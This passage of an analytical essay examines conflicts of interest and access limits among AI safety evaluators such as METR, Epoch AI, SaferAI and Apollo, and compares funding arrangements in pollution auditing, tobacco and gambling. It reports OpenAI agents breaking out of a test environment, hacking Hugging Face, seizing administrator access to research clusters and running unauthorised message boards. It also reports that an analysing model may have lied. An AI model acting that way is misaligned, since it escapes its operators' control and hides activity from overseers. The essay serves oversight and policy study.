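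METR's summary doesn't indicate whether any company left. The four that stayed include the most important American developers, which limits the possible damage from an undisclosed exit. xAI is missing, but readers can't tell whether it refused, left or was never invited. The option to leave silently also removes the main deterrent to leaving, since customers and politicians would probably assume the worst about a company that withdrew publicly just after reading a report on its own safety. But some of the four might not have joined without that option, which would have left METR with less to report.

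Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. In a "redaction summary statement", METR says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This statement is useful but narrow, because METR decided what counted as important. It admits that companies removed several "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and that these removals did not trigger a warning to readers. Details that are irrelevant to whether the industry as a whole could lose control of its agents can still matter a great deal to someone choosing between Google and OpenAI.

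METR is unusually frank about why it accepted these terms. It says its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

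Careful researchers would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim anyway, and METR doesn't say in its statement whether it was equally strict with weak claims that favoured the companies. Still, the statement is more direct evidence of influence than Dan Hendrycks's account of unnamed groups that were afraid to criticise Anthropic, because METR is describing its own decisions and had little to gain from admitting them.

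METR thinks the effect was limited, and stands by its claims and conclusions. It calls the project an excellent step forward, but acknowledges that it was not designed to provide "robust accountability". METR may well be right about the effect, but that assurance deserves less weight than its acknowledgement of the project's limits. The students in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment were also sincere, and their guesses still favoured the side they had been given.

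Access also restricts what METR's staff can say elsewhere. METR tells them not to use non-public information when they comment on AI companies, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that a particular company is nowhere near some level of capability. This protects secrets that METR has promised to keep. But the staff may know more about these companies than almost any other outsiders, and they can't use much of that knowledge in public debate.

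### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published 37 pages of findings, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of theirs.

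Three people did the outside investigation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | What OpenAI allowed | What it did not allow, or the two sides left out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added | Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies worked |
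| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Later events |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and interviews with nine researchers | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, or to the main model involved |
| Publication | A description of the scope and terms | Any non-public information that OpenAI chose to redact |

OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers from the main model, so it may not have been singling out the investigators. But the investigators could not rerun that model to see what had caused its behaviour, or analyse its training data. On 28 July, the day before the two sides agreed terms, METR had called for outsiders to have both kinds of access to the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

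The choice of dates also mattered. Platformer notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. This was arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face because it concerned OpenAI's control over its own computers, but it fell outside METR's scope and OpenAI said very little about it.

METR's three visits to OpenAI show how much an evaluator's findings can depend on a company's goodwill. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. If OpenAI had refused further access, METR would have had to publish a worse account or nothing.

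METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It needed the credits because people could not have read so many long transcripts in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, therefore did most of the analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

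The credits probably mattered less as money to METR, which had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. METR lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It has also received grants recommended by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Redwood relies mainly on Coefficient Giving. Tallinn's fund and Coefficient Giving both have ties to Anthropic, so any influence from their money should have made the investigators harder on OpenAI, but their need for access gave them a reason to be easier on it.

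The investigators write that they were "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. After feedback from OpenAI, they made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". They stand by their substantive findings, but many readers would have learned about the incident mostly from the report's emphasis and tone. Nobody has published the earlier versions.

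Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how to describe *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One praised the investigators' work but wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Another called it "much better than just having a first party report". Both can be right, because the investigators lacked the freedom that independence requires but still told the public a lot that OpenAI might not have disclosed.

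### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Companies control what METR sees of their models, but in the case of FrontierMath, a company could see most of the evaluator's test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write them, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

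Epoch revised its paper around the launch of o3 to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the work. Its contract had barred it from naming its funder until around then. In January 2025 a LessWrong post drew attention to the revision, and it emerged that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed had not known. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and said it should have "negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors.

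Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used far more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

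Epoch then published who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to be more open with contributors. It also kept some solutions from OpenAI. If OpenAI had trained a model on the solutions it could see, the model should do better on those problems than on the hidden ones. In January 2026, Epoch reported results for GPT-5.2 Pro on the hardest part of the benchmark. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't (50%). The hidden problems may have been easier, but the result doesn't support the suspicion of cheating.

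Readers can therefore trust FrontierMath more now than in December 2024, although OpenAI still paid for it. Hiding the solutions doesn't undo the harm to the mathematicians. Like the members of OpenAI's child-safety coalition, they didn't know who was paying, and some might have refused to help one AI company measure its own models if they had known.

### Rating companies without their permission

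SaferAI avoids most of the access problem because it rates AI companies' safety practices mainly from what they publish. Its conflicts of interest come instead from its funding and advisers. Tallinn, its main funder, invested in Anthropic and observed its board meetings, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher on SaferAI's advisory board gives input on technical projects, including its rating method. SaferAI had published no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

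SaferAI's ratings cover twelve companies and 65 criteria, and Anthropic consistently ranks first. But SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports three downgrades, although the scores it gives (2.2, 1.9 and the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5) show only two.

The downgrades are good evidence against the idea that SaferAI simply protects Anthropic. They are weaker evidence that the ties have had no effect, because a customer or politician comparing companies may care more about who ranks first than about the score, and Anthropic could lose half a point and still rank first. The method could also favour Anthropic without anyone scoring it dishonestly. For example, criteria that gave a lot of credit for detailed written policies would help a company that writes many of them.

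Outsiders can partly check SaferAI's ratings because it publishes its method. Someone with no ties to any AI company could choose new weights for the 65 criteria and see whether Anthropic still came first. They couldn't do the same with the Frontier Risk Report, because much of its evidence is secret. But a company that writes excellent policies and ignores them could do well in SaferAI's ratings, and only someone with access to the company would find out.

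### Is the access worth the restraint?

Evaluators can test models that anyone can use without the company's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that METR carried out with "no company involvement". Such evaluations can't show what a company does with models it hasn't released, how well it monitors them or what has gone wrong.

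METR says that better access makes its conclusions stronger. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation. METR's *June 2026 progress report* says that the access behind the Frontier Risk Report let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR has an interest in saying this because much of its work depends on access, but some of its publications support the claim.

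In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR, which had seen non-public material, wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It found that a staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". Few readers could have discovered this themselves. METR published both its original review and a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

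The criticism would have damaged Anthropic more if METR had also thought the model dangerous, but METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

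METR doesn't seem to have lost access by publishing criticism so far. It reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring system. They reported several new weaknesses in October, two months after the Hugging Face report. The companies may have invited METR back because they think outside scrutiny helps them, or because METR had been restrained. The invitations are consistent with either explanation.

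Access has not stopped the investigators from warning publicly about the incident. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate. METR seems more restrained in what it says about particular companies than about the dangers of AI, which fits its decision not to compare the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report.

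But an evaluator can also reassure people about things it hasn't seen. In its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took comfort from OpenAI having detected its models' bad behaviour and shared examples. It thought this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. According to the later investigation by METR and Redwood, agents obtained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, the day the post appeared. OpenAI began a security investigation only on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI researchers also said that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

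METR's June summary doesn't mention message boards. OpenAI may not have known about them yet, or may have known and not told METR, or METR may have known and been unable to say so. The public can't tell which of these happened, though they would reflect very differently on the two organisations. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Some countries and states are starting to give outsiders legal rights of access, but METR had no such right in this case.

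On balance, the access looks worth having. Without it, the public would know almost nothing about how AI agents behave inside these companies except what the companies choose to say. But METR's findings are stronger evidence of problems than of safety, because a company has every reason to allow favorable findings. Readers can be fairly confident that a weakness METR reports at OpenAI exists, but when METR reports that a risk is low, they also have to trust that the company showed it enough.

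Someone could measure the effect of this restraint by comparing METR's private and public reports. METR wrote private reports for all four companies before the companies decided what it could publish. Its private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident contained over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to quote thirty of them directly. A reader who was bound by confidentiality and did not need future access could read both versions and judge whether the public ones left a fair impression.

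## Which rules can an organisation adopt to protect itself?

METR can't give itself a legal right to test AI companies' models, but it can decide whose money to take. Any safety group can also decide which of its staff work on what, and how much to tell its readers. The groups have chosen quite different rules:

| Group | Money from AI companies | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Refuses it, as it does all corporate donations | Takes foundation grants, mostly not tied to projects |
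| METR | Refuses it, but uses the companies' models for free | Refuses gifts from frontier AI companies' employees |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses it from frontier AI companies | Refuses gifts from their employees |
| Apollo Research | Charges market fees | Takes no other grants or investments from clients |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it | Publishes donations of $70,000 or more |

### Refusing the money

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has taken no corporate donations since mid-2022. Refusing this money prevents companies from threatening to withdraw it or using it to help the institute outgrow harsher critics. Foundations can still do both. The institute says its foundation grants generally support its work as a whole. That makes it harder for a funder to choose the group's subject, as the American Fund for Public Service may have done with the NAACP, but the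 funder can still stop giving.

METR has tightened its policy on donations from people who work at AI companies. In an earlier appeal, it was open to them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and together provided less than half of its funding. On a budget of $20 million, that would have allowed almost $10 million from employees of the companies it tested. By March 2026, its stated rule excluded donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone METR worked with directly on major decisions about risk. METR told Transformer that it was much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

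METR has since made the rule stricter. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can't accept donations made "by or at the direction of" frontier AI companies' employees. The words "at the direction of" cover donations that employees make through donor-advised funds, which legally own the money but normally follow the donor's recommendations.

METR has not said how much money it has turned down, but it could forgo a lot in the future. TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match total about $76 billion. A thousandth of that would be $76 million, slightly more than the $71 million in commitments that METR reported in August 2026 for the previous six months. METR can evidently raise a lot of money elsewhere, though some of those commitments may date from before the complete ban. A less famous group with the same rule might have to shrink.

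Refusing gifts can also strengthen another tie to industry, the movement of staff to AI companies. METR said in its earlier appeal that it competes with these companies for researchers and that their "skyrocketing" pay made recruiting harder. If the new rule leaves METR with less money for salaries, more of its staff may go to work for the companies it evaluates.

The ban on employees' gifts does not cover investors. METR would refuse $1,000 from an Anthropic engineer, but it accepts grants recommended by the fund of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tarbell also refuses donations from employees, but the main funder of its publication, Transformer, is Coefficient Giving, whose largest donors invested early in Anthropic. There is a reasonable case for being stricter with employees, since they are the people an evaluator deals with. Practicality probably matters too,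 because a safety group that refused money from all of Anthropic's investors would give up most of the field's philanthropic funding.

METR also accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. It could afford to pay for some of this use. The $400,000 in credits it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack equalled about 0.6% of what it had just raised. Paying would turn the gift into a purchase, but OpenAI would still decide whether to give METR access.

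Groups can survive without industry money, as Greenpeace and AVAC have for decades. It is harder to show that refusing money makes a group more honest, because the groups that refuse it were probably more critical to begin with. A group that refuses money can also have other reasons to stay on good terms with a company. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its investigators still had future invitations in mind when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

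### Charging a market fee

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn fair pay, as they do in larger, well-established industries. It generally charges clients the market value of its work. It refuses any job where the pay depends on the result, and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

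A fee has some advantages over a gift. It pays for a defined piece of work, so once Apollo has signed a contract, the client owes the money even if the findings are damaging to it. A gift can also leave the recipient feeling indebted, as Malmendier and Schmidt's participants did after a small one. A market price also makes favours easier to spot. If similar evaluations cost $300,000 and one company pays $1 million, someone can ask what the other $700,000 was for. This check is currently weak because only a few companies build frontier models and there may be few prices to compare.

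Apollo's rules do not stop a client from leaving after a harsh report. Suppose an evaluator does two evaluations a year for each of three companies, at $500,000 per evaluation. If it writes a harsh report about one of them, it still receives the $500,000 for that report. But if the company takes its later business elsewhere, the evaluator loses $1 million a year, a third of its income. Apollo seems to regard market fees as temporary, since it says other mechanisms may be promising once the field is more mature.

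Drug research gives another reason for caution. Researchers' pay seldom depends on a trial's result, yet Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did.

Apollo's business has also changed since it published these rules in November 2025. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It was also setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If an AI company buys that software and also hires Apollo to test its models, Apollo could lose a software customer by reporting a harsh test result. The rules cover grants and investments from clients but don't mention product sales. Apollo says it has added governance mechanisms to keep it true to its mission, and these might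 deal with the problem.

Apollo also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. The field's largest funder uses this practice, called recusal, much more widely.

### When everyone knows everyone

Coefficient Giving has largely kept the conflict-of-interest rules it had as Open Philanthropy. Everyone who investigates or recommends grants must list the financial interests and relationships that could affect their work, including those with family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. They must update the list at least once a year. The legal team decides what to do about each conflict. It may bring in an independent reviewer, take the grantmaker off the case, or have the grantmaker disclose the conflict to the other people approving the grant.

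Staff also can't trade shares on a restricted list. They have to disclose gifts worth more than $50 and get approval before accepting any outside pay.

The new version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, adds a section that discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees. That section would not have covered Luke Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board in 2023, because Anthropic is a company, though the general rules would still have applied. The new version also softens one passage. Open Philanthropy's legal team drew up a list of conflicts that "requires" grantmakers to take certain steps, while Coefficient's legal team "recommends" them. Both versions refer to required steps elsewhere, so the practice may be the same.

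Recusal works best when somebody else can do the job, and Coefficient's legal team considers whether good alternative reviewers exist. Suppose five grantmakers understand AI evaluation well, and four of them have close friends at a group that applies for money. If all four step aside, the fifth must judge the application with no expert colleague to check the decision. Coefficient might reasonably accept disclosure instead of recusal. The rule is therefore likely to be weakest where people in the field know each other best.

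A funder can recuse staff who have a conflict of interest, but that doesn't remove its donors' conflicts. A grantmaker with no Anthropic shares and no friends at the company still spends money that comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose nonprofit holds billions of dollars of Anthropic shares.

Outsiders also can't tell from a public summary how often people recuse themselves. Coefficient could publish a yearly count of disclosures, independent reviews and recusals without naming anybody. If the count showed hundreds of disclosed friendships and only two recusals, critics would have a much stronger argument.

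### Can disclosure make advice worse?

METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it hasn't managed to resolve. But Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure could leave people worse off.

In one experiment, students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and suggest a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high estimates knew about this conflict of interest.

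Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with a secret conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed suggested about $24. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4, but it led the estimators to discount the advice by less than $3 more. As a result, the estimators earned less money and the advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that having given a warning permits them to put their own interests first. An AI evaluator is less free to exaggerate than a student guessing at coins, because other experts may check the evaluator's work. But the feeling of permission could affect anyone. A researcher who has disclosed a donor's Anthropic shares at the start of a report might worry less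 about the wording of the rest.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on the details. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure could also make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put their clients first.

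Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people sometimes follow the advice despite distrusting the adviser, because rejecting it would seem like an accusation. This pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

Disclosure probably does the most good before a group accepts the money. A director who imagines writing "a third of our budget comes from Anthropic employees" at the top of a report about Anthropic may decide to refuse the gifts. Disclosure also helps people who can act on the information, such as the two groups that left OpenAI's child-safety coalition when they learned who was paying for it. It is much less useful to someone who reads a report and doesn't know how far to discount it.

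### Why ten donors may not be ten sources

A group can also depend less on any one donor. For example, a group might spend $10 million a year on fifty staff, have $2 million in savings, and get 60% of its budget, or $6 million, from its largest donor. If that donor left over a critical report, the savings would cover the gap for four months, and then about thirty people would lose their jobs.

If the largest donor provides 20%, the same savings cover the gap for a year, which gives the group time to find another donor. Even if it doesn't find one, it loses about ten people instead of thirty, so its director can publish the critical report with much less fear.

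This protection depends on donors making up their minds separately. Suppose ten donors give $1 million each, and each has a 10% chance of leaving after a harsh report about Anthropic. If their decisions are independent, the chance that the group loses at least half its budget is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k}\approx 0.0016$$

or about 1 in 600. But if all ten work at Anthropic, follow the same internal discussions and use the same philanthropic adviser, they might all stay or all leave together. The chance of losing half the budget is then 1 in 10, about sixty times as high, and the group would lose the other half as well. The average loss is $1 million in both cases, so a director who only looked at the average would miss the danger.

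Most real groups of donors fall somewhere in between. If *n* donors give equal amounts, and the correlation between any two donors' giving is *ρ*, their total is about as stable as the total from this many independent donors:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ten donors and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 1.8.

Donors who hold the same shares could all cut their gifts at once in a crash, even if they never speak to one another. But one critical report won't cause a crash, so shared workplaces and friendships among donors are the greater threat to a group that wants to publish such a report.

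METR lists many donors, including the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. But the list doesn't give amounts, so outsiders can't work out how much the largest donor provides. The donors may also be less varied than they look. Besides Tallinn's fund, they include Schmidt Sciences, the charity of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. Anthropic named Schmidt as another investor in its 2021 funding round.

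Epoch AI discloses the size of its grants, so readers can see that it still depends heavily on one donor. Epoch's *Funders* lists three grants from Coefficient in 2026, worth $26.1 million in total. The largest was $22.7 million in October for general support, and the others were for computing costs and a tracker of data centres.

A group may hesitate to criticise a funder that provides only a small share of its budget, as the Nature Conservancy's first response to BP's oil spill suggests. Diversifying its funding makes a group less afraid of losing money, but doesn't stop it from protecting a relationship it values for other reasons.

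### Anthropic's rule for its reviewers

The company under review can set rules too. Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has included conditions for the outside organisations that review its risk reports. The organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. Under the policy, Anthropic should also avoid reviewers that "depend entirely" on AI companies' business for their money and standing.

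Including the reviewers' bosses is sensible, because a manager with shares could soften a report without having worked on it. But the word "entirely" means that an evaluator that earned 90% of its income from AI companies might qualify. The list also omits close friends, whom Coefficient's grantmakers have to disclose, as well as former jobs at Anthropic and the hope of a future job there.

The largest gap concerns the employee donations that Holden Karnofsky warned about, since a reviewer could get half its budget from them without owning any Anthropic shares. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic wanted reviewers with "a broad lack of any connections" that could create a real or apparent conflict of interest, and that such reviewers could be hard to find. He thought government agencies were unlikely to publicly judge a particular company's practices. Anthropic had credible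 candidates but was still working out which organisations could do the job.

METR's ban on gifts from employees removes the problem of donations, and a group that wants to review Anthropic now has a practical reason to copy it. The policy on reviews of Anthropic also gives reviewers more freedom than METR had at OpenAI in June. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

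Anthropic must get a full review only when a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information. Karnofsky explained that reviewing is still experimental, and that Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer it had chosen. A change in April let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

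### Groups without a published policy

In March 2026 Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from frontier companies' employees. Publishing one is not unusual or difficult. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, for example, links to its approach to conflicts of interest above blog posts such as Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

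The heads of two of the groups without policies, Dan Hendrycks and Nate Soares, signed the November statement calling Anthropic unsafe, so the missing policies don't show that these groups are timid. A published rule would still help them, because most of the Anthropic employees' money has yet to arrive. A group that sets a limit before anyone offers it $5 million can apply the limit without insulting the donor. If it waits, it will have to decide with a particular donor and budget gap in mind.

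## Does it help to change who pays and who chooses the watchdog?

A safety group can turn down a company's money, but it can't stop the company from hiring a friendlier evaluator. Only a body with power over the whole market, usually a government, can do that. The strongest evidence on whether doing so helps comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required some heavily polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, but auditors had to renew their state certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

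These safeguards achieved little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues say auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

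Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half of 473 plants at random and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from separate colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
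4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants in the new one. So the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

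The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases just above the limit. Honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI company that receives a bad report from an evaluator may face no penalty.

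Duflo and colleagues can't say which change mattered most, because they introduced the first three together. When they added the fourth, a bonus for accuracy, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system, relative to the others. The bonus therefore seems to have helped, though other things could have changed at the same time.

The changes probably also depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay and still skip the measurements if nobody checked their work. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with the checks. A government that copied only the central fund could not count on the same results.

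The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and checkers might start colluding over time. About 30% of plants filed no audit under either system. Gujarat was still convinced enough to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in its January 2015 rules, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Nobody seems to have published an equally careful measurement of how honest the audits have been since.

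### Splitting the bill with the government

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies air pollution, with some of its funding coming from companies that cause that pollution. A 1977 law required American carmakers to test the health effects of their exhaust. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science", with regulators and industry distrusting each other's work. In 1980 the two sides set up the institute together. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it pays half of the institute's core budget and 28 vehicle and engine companies pay the other half.

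Greenbaum, who was the institute's president, describes how it limits its sponsors' influence. The EPA and the companies must agree on the board, and they help to set research priorities every five years. The board then appoints one committee to choose the studies and another to review the results, without consulting the sponsors. The institute publishes every result, even those a sponsor dislikes. It takes no policy positions, because its board worried that people would read later findings as support for a position it had taken.

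These rules faced a hard test in the late 1990s. In 1997, the EPA set new limits on fine particles in the air, based on two large studies that had linked them to early death. Industry groups and politicians questioned whether the studies were reliable. The Health Effects Institute organised an independent reanalysis, which confirmed the findings in 2000, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). Carmakers had helped to pay for a body that strengthened the case for regulations many companies disliked. Annual reports tend to feature an organisation's successes, so this case doesn't show how the institute usually behaves. But its rules gave the companies no opportunity to block the result.

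Sponsors can still reduce their funding. The EPA gave the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). In September 2025 it awarded $15 million for the next five years, according to HigherGov, which tracks federal grants. If the two grants cover the same work, that is a 40% cut before inflation. There is no sign that the EPA was punishing the institute for a finding. Because the institute has two kinds of sponsor, neither can close it by leaving, but either could take away half of its core budget.

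A similar institute, funded half by AI companies and half by a government, could study whether AI models help people build biological weapons. It couldn't campaign for a law, so it would not replace advocacy groups.

### Making tobacco companies pay for their critics

The Truth Initiative does campaign, and a legal settlement originally required tobacco companies to fund it. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 states. The settlement created the foundation, then called the American Legacy Foundation, to discourage young people from smoking. The companies owed it $250 million for public education in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years, plus $25 million a year for nine years, for a total of almost $1.7 billion. The settlement also closed three industry-funded research groups, according to Truth Initiative's *The Master Settlement Agreement*.

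The foundation's advertisements were far ruder about tobacco companies than a charity would risk being about a voluntary donor. In one, young people parked a wood chipper outside a tobacco company's offices and offered it as the "Shredder 2000", for destroying embarrassing documents. The companies couldn't stop paying in response, but the settlement banned any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company, and the tobacco company Lorillard sued under that ban in 2002.

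The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the advertisements were within the rules, but that tobacco companies could sue the foundation over alleged violations. Chief Marketer's *'Truth' Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reports that the case had hampered the campaign and could have shut the foundation down. Compulsory funding gives a watchdog less freedom if the companies can negotiate limits on what it says.

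The largest payments lasted only five years. Myers (2018) explains in *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement (the MSA)* that they depended on the big companies keeping nearly all of the cigarette market. The campaign has continued with less money. The Washington State Attorney General cites peer-reviewed research showing that it helped stop young people from taking up smoking. The fall in smoking wasn't all due to the campaign, because the companies also raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000.

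The states received far more money than the foundation but spent most of it on things other than reducing smoking. Myers, who led an anti-smoking group, calculates that states collected $425 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes between 2000 and 2018 and spent 2.6% of it on preventing smoking or helping people quit. States had promised to spend a significant share of the settlement money this way, but the settlement did not require them to. A government that charges AI companies for oversight could likewise spend the money elsewhere unless the law reserves it for oversight.

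### Britain's gambling levy

For almost two decades before it imposed a mandatory levy, Britain let gambling companies decide how much to give towards research, education and treatment for gambling harm. Their licences required a contribution but set no minimum, and some companies gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment and commissioned research.

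In its 2023 white paper, *High Stakes*, the government concluded that this system had failed. Companies gave unequal and unpredictable amounts, which made it hard to plan services, and many people distrusted work that depended on the industry's goodwill. NHS England had already decided in 2022 to stop taking GambleAware's money, partly because patients were uncomfortable with its source. The charity regulator later rejected a complaint that GambleAware was biased towards the industry. So the voluntary system had lost the trust of patients and doctors even though no one had proved that companies influenced the charity.

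Since April 2025, gambling companies have had to pay a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of the money they keep after paying out winnings. Online companies pay the highest rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, roughly twice what GambleAware had been receiving. Half is for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. The Gambling Commission collects the money, and public bodies decide how to spend it without the companies' involvement.

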